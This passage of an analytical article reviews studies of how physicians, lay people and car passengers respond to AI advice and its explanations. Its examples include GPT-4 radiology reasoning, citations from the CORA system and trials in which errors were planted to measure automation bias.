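| Form of advice | GPT-4 right | Accepted right diagnoses | Accepted wrong diagnoses | Gain in accuracy, in points |
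|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | 5.0 |
| Ranked list of five | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% | 2.5 |
| Step-by-step argument | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | 12.2 |

Radiologists did significantly better than without help only when they saw the step-by-step argument. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The table supports this only when the argument is compared with the ranked list. Radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses about as often with the argument as with the diagnosis alone, so the argument mainly led them to accept more correct ones.

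GPT-4 was also right about one more patient when it reasoned step by step, which could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points between the group that saw this reasoning and the group that saw only a diagnosis. The advantage remained significant when the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct, but not when they kept only the cases in which all three forms of advice were right or all three were wrong. However, this left out many cases where the advice could have made a difference.

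The radiologists also didn't seem to mind faulty explanations. They accepted correct diagnoses 94.0% of the time when the step-by-step explanation was wrong and 90.8% when it was right. The two figures come from different patients, so the small difference means little, but radiologists who used the explanation to judge the diagnosis should have accepted it less often when the explanation was wrong. Perhaps they mostly compared GPT-4's diagnosis with what they saw in the scan. That would be a sensible use of their expertise, but it would make the explanation less important than it appears.

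The ranked list did surprisingly badly, given that physicians routinely compare several possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and so discourages people from thinking of anything else. The LSAT experiment gave some reason to hope that explaining every option helps readers catch errors, but the right answer to an LSAT question is always among the options. GPT-4's list left out the correct diagnosis for four of the 20 patients.

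Subspecialty knowledge didn't clearly change how much the step-by-step argument helped radiologists. On cases from their own subspecialty, they were 13.0 points more accurate with it than without help, close to the 12.2 points for the whole sample. These figures measure overall accuracy, so they don't show whether specialists accepted fewer wrong diagnoses.

### Citations that seem to support the answer

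Physicians can also check an answer against its sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians each answer 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering alone, the physicians saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages it used. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own answer. CORA was right on roughly 87% of the questions.

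The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The table covers the decisions in which only the physician or only CORA was right at first.

| Physician's view of the citations | Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | Physician right, CORA wrong: gave up the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 15 of 23 (65.2%) |
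| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 2 of 25 (8.0%) |

When physicians saw no support, they distinguished good advice from bad fairly well, with a sensitivity ($d'$) of about 0.99. Their $d'$ was only about 0.34 when they saw support, because they gave up most of their right answers as well as most of their wrong ones. Physicians were therefore much more willing to accept CORA's answer when there was apparent support, whether or not the answer was correct.

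The evidence for this is limited. Only 48 decisions involved a physician who was right and a system that was wrong. Chanda and colleagues also didn't control which citations seemed supportive, and physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more inclined to rate its sources as supporting it. Since every physician saw citations, the experiment can't show whether physicians would have resisted the same wrong answers better without citations.

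The physicians also had some reason to take support as a good sign. When most of those who rated a question's citations saw support, CORA was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. CORA was right in 171 of the 219 decisions in the table, and the physicians ended up right in 141. They would have done better overall by always following CORA, as people in Berger and colleagues' datasets would have done by always following their AI advice, but they would have been wrong in the 31 cases where they correctly declined to follow it.

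### Deliberately wrong advice

Training in AI doesn't reliably protect physicians from wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations.

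Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the faulty set scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the average loss on those cases was about 28 points. The comparison group received correct advice on the same cases, and no group worked without ChatGPT, so the difference combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of the help that correct advice would have given.

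Unlike the trial, an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium* (2026), varied the explanations. In that experiment, systematically biased recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

Physicians did better with a direct warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial of 72 physicians trained in AI. ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations contained planted errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating averaged across three different language models and shown as a number and a traffic light. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

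The traffic light doesn't show how ChatGPT reached its answer. It can help because it is related to whether the answer is correct, like the imaginary heat-map that highlights punctuation when a model is wrong. The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the light and how much from the benchmark figure. The light would be less useful if the other models tended to make the same mistakes as ChatGPT, as they might when the errors aren't planted.

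### Radiologists and other physicians

An experiment from 2022 compared experts with less expert readers, though it used simulated advice instead of a language model. The participants, 132 radiologists and 88 physicians from internal or emergency medicine, each read eight chest X-rays with advice that was wrong for two of them. Some saw a box around the suspicious area, and others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition for comparison. The researchers called the box a local explanation and the typical X-ray a global one, although both accompanied advice about one patient. Human radiologists had prepared both kinds, so the experiment tested how people respond to explanations, not whether explanations are faithful.

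When the advice was right, physicians made the correct diagnosis 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with comparison images. When it was wrong, they were correct only 23.6% of the time with boxes and 26.1% with comparison images, and the difference between those two rates could be due to chance. Physicians also aligned with the advice more quickly when they saw boxes, whether it was right or wrong.

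When the advice was correct, the boxes helped radiologists only if the system reported low confidence, and helped the other physicians only if it reported high confidence. Radiologists' usefulness ratings also differed more between correct and incorrect advice than the other physicians' ratings did. Radiologists were therefore somewhat better at recognising good advice, but this doesn't show that the explanations helped them reject bad advice.

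People without medical training may have trouble before they reach the explanation. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios. Language models on their own identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people using any other source they chose. The paper identifies the interaction between user and model as the problem. A physician is likely to have an advantage, because knowing which symptoms matter helps with both asking the question and judging the answer.

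### Passengers

Passengers can often check a car's explanation against the road. If the car says it is braking for a cyclist, they can look for one. *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman and Kirsh, 2024) tested how 232 people reacted to wrong explanations during simulated rides. The errors made people less comfortable relying on the car and less confident in its ability. People also rated the driving lower, even though it was identical. Those with more expertise gave higher ratings in general, but this doesn't show that they were better at judging when the car deserved them.

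A wrong explanation is a good reason to trust the car less if the same perception system guides both the steering and the explanations, because a car that reports a cyclist who isn't there might also brake for one. If a separate language model writes the explanations, the mistake may have nothing to do with the driving, and a fluent explanation is likewise little reason to trust the car more.

Explanations can raise trust. *What's Happening* (2025) describes a system in which a language model explains a self-driving car's actions to its passengers through text, images and sound, and reports that trust rose by over 30% in ordinary environments. But a rise in trust doesn't show whether passengers would notice that the car was about to make a mistake. To measure that, researchers could let passengers take over in simulated rides, have the car make an occasional dangerous choice, and compare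 how often people step in with and without explanations. They would also have to count how often people took over when the car was driving safely.
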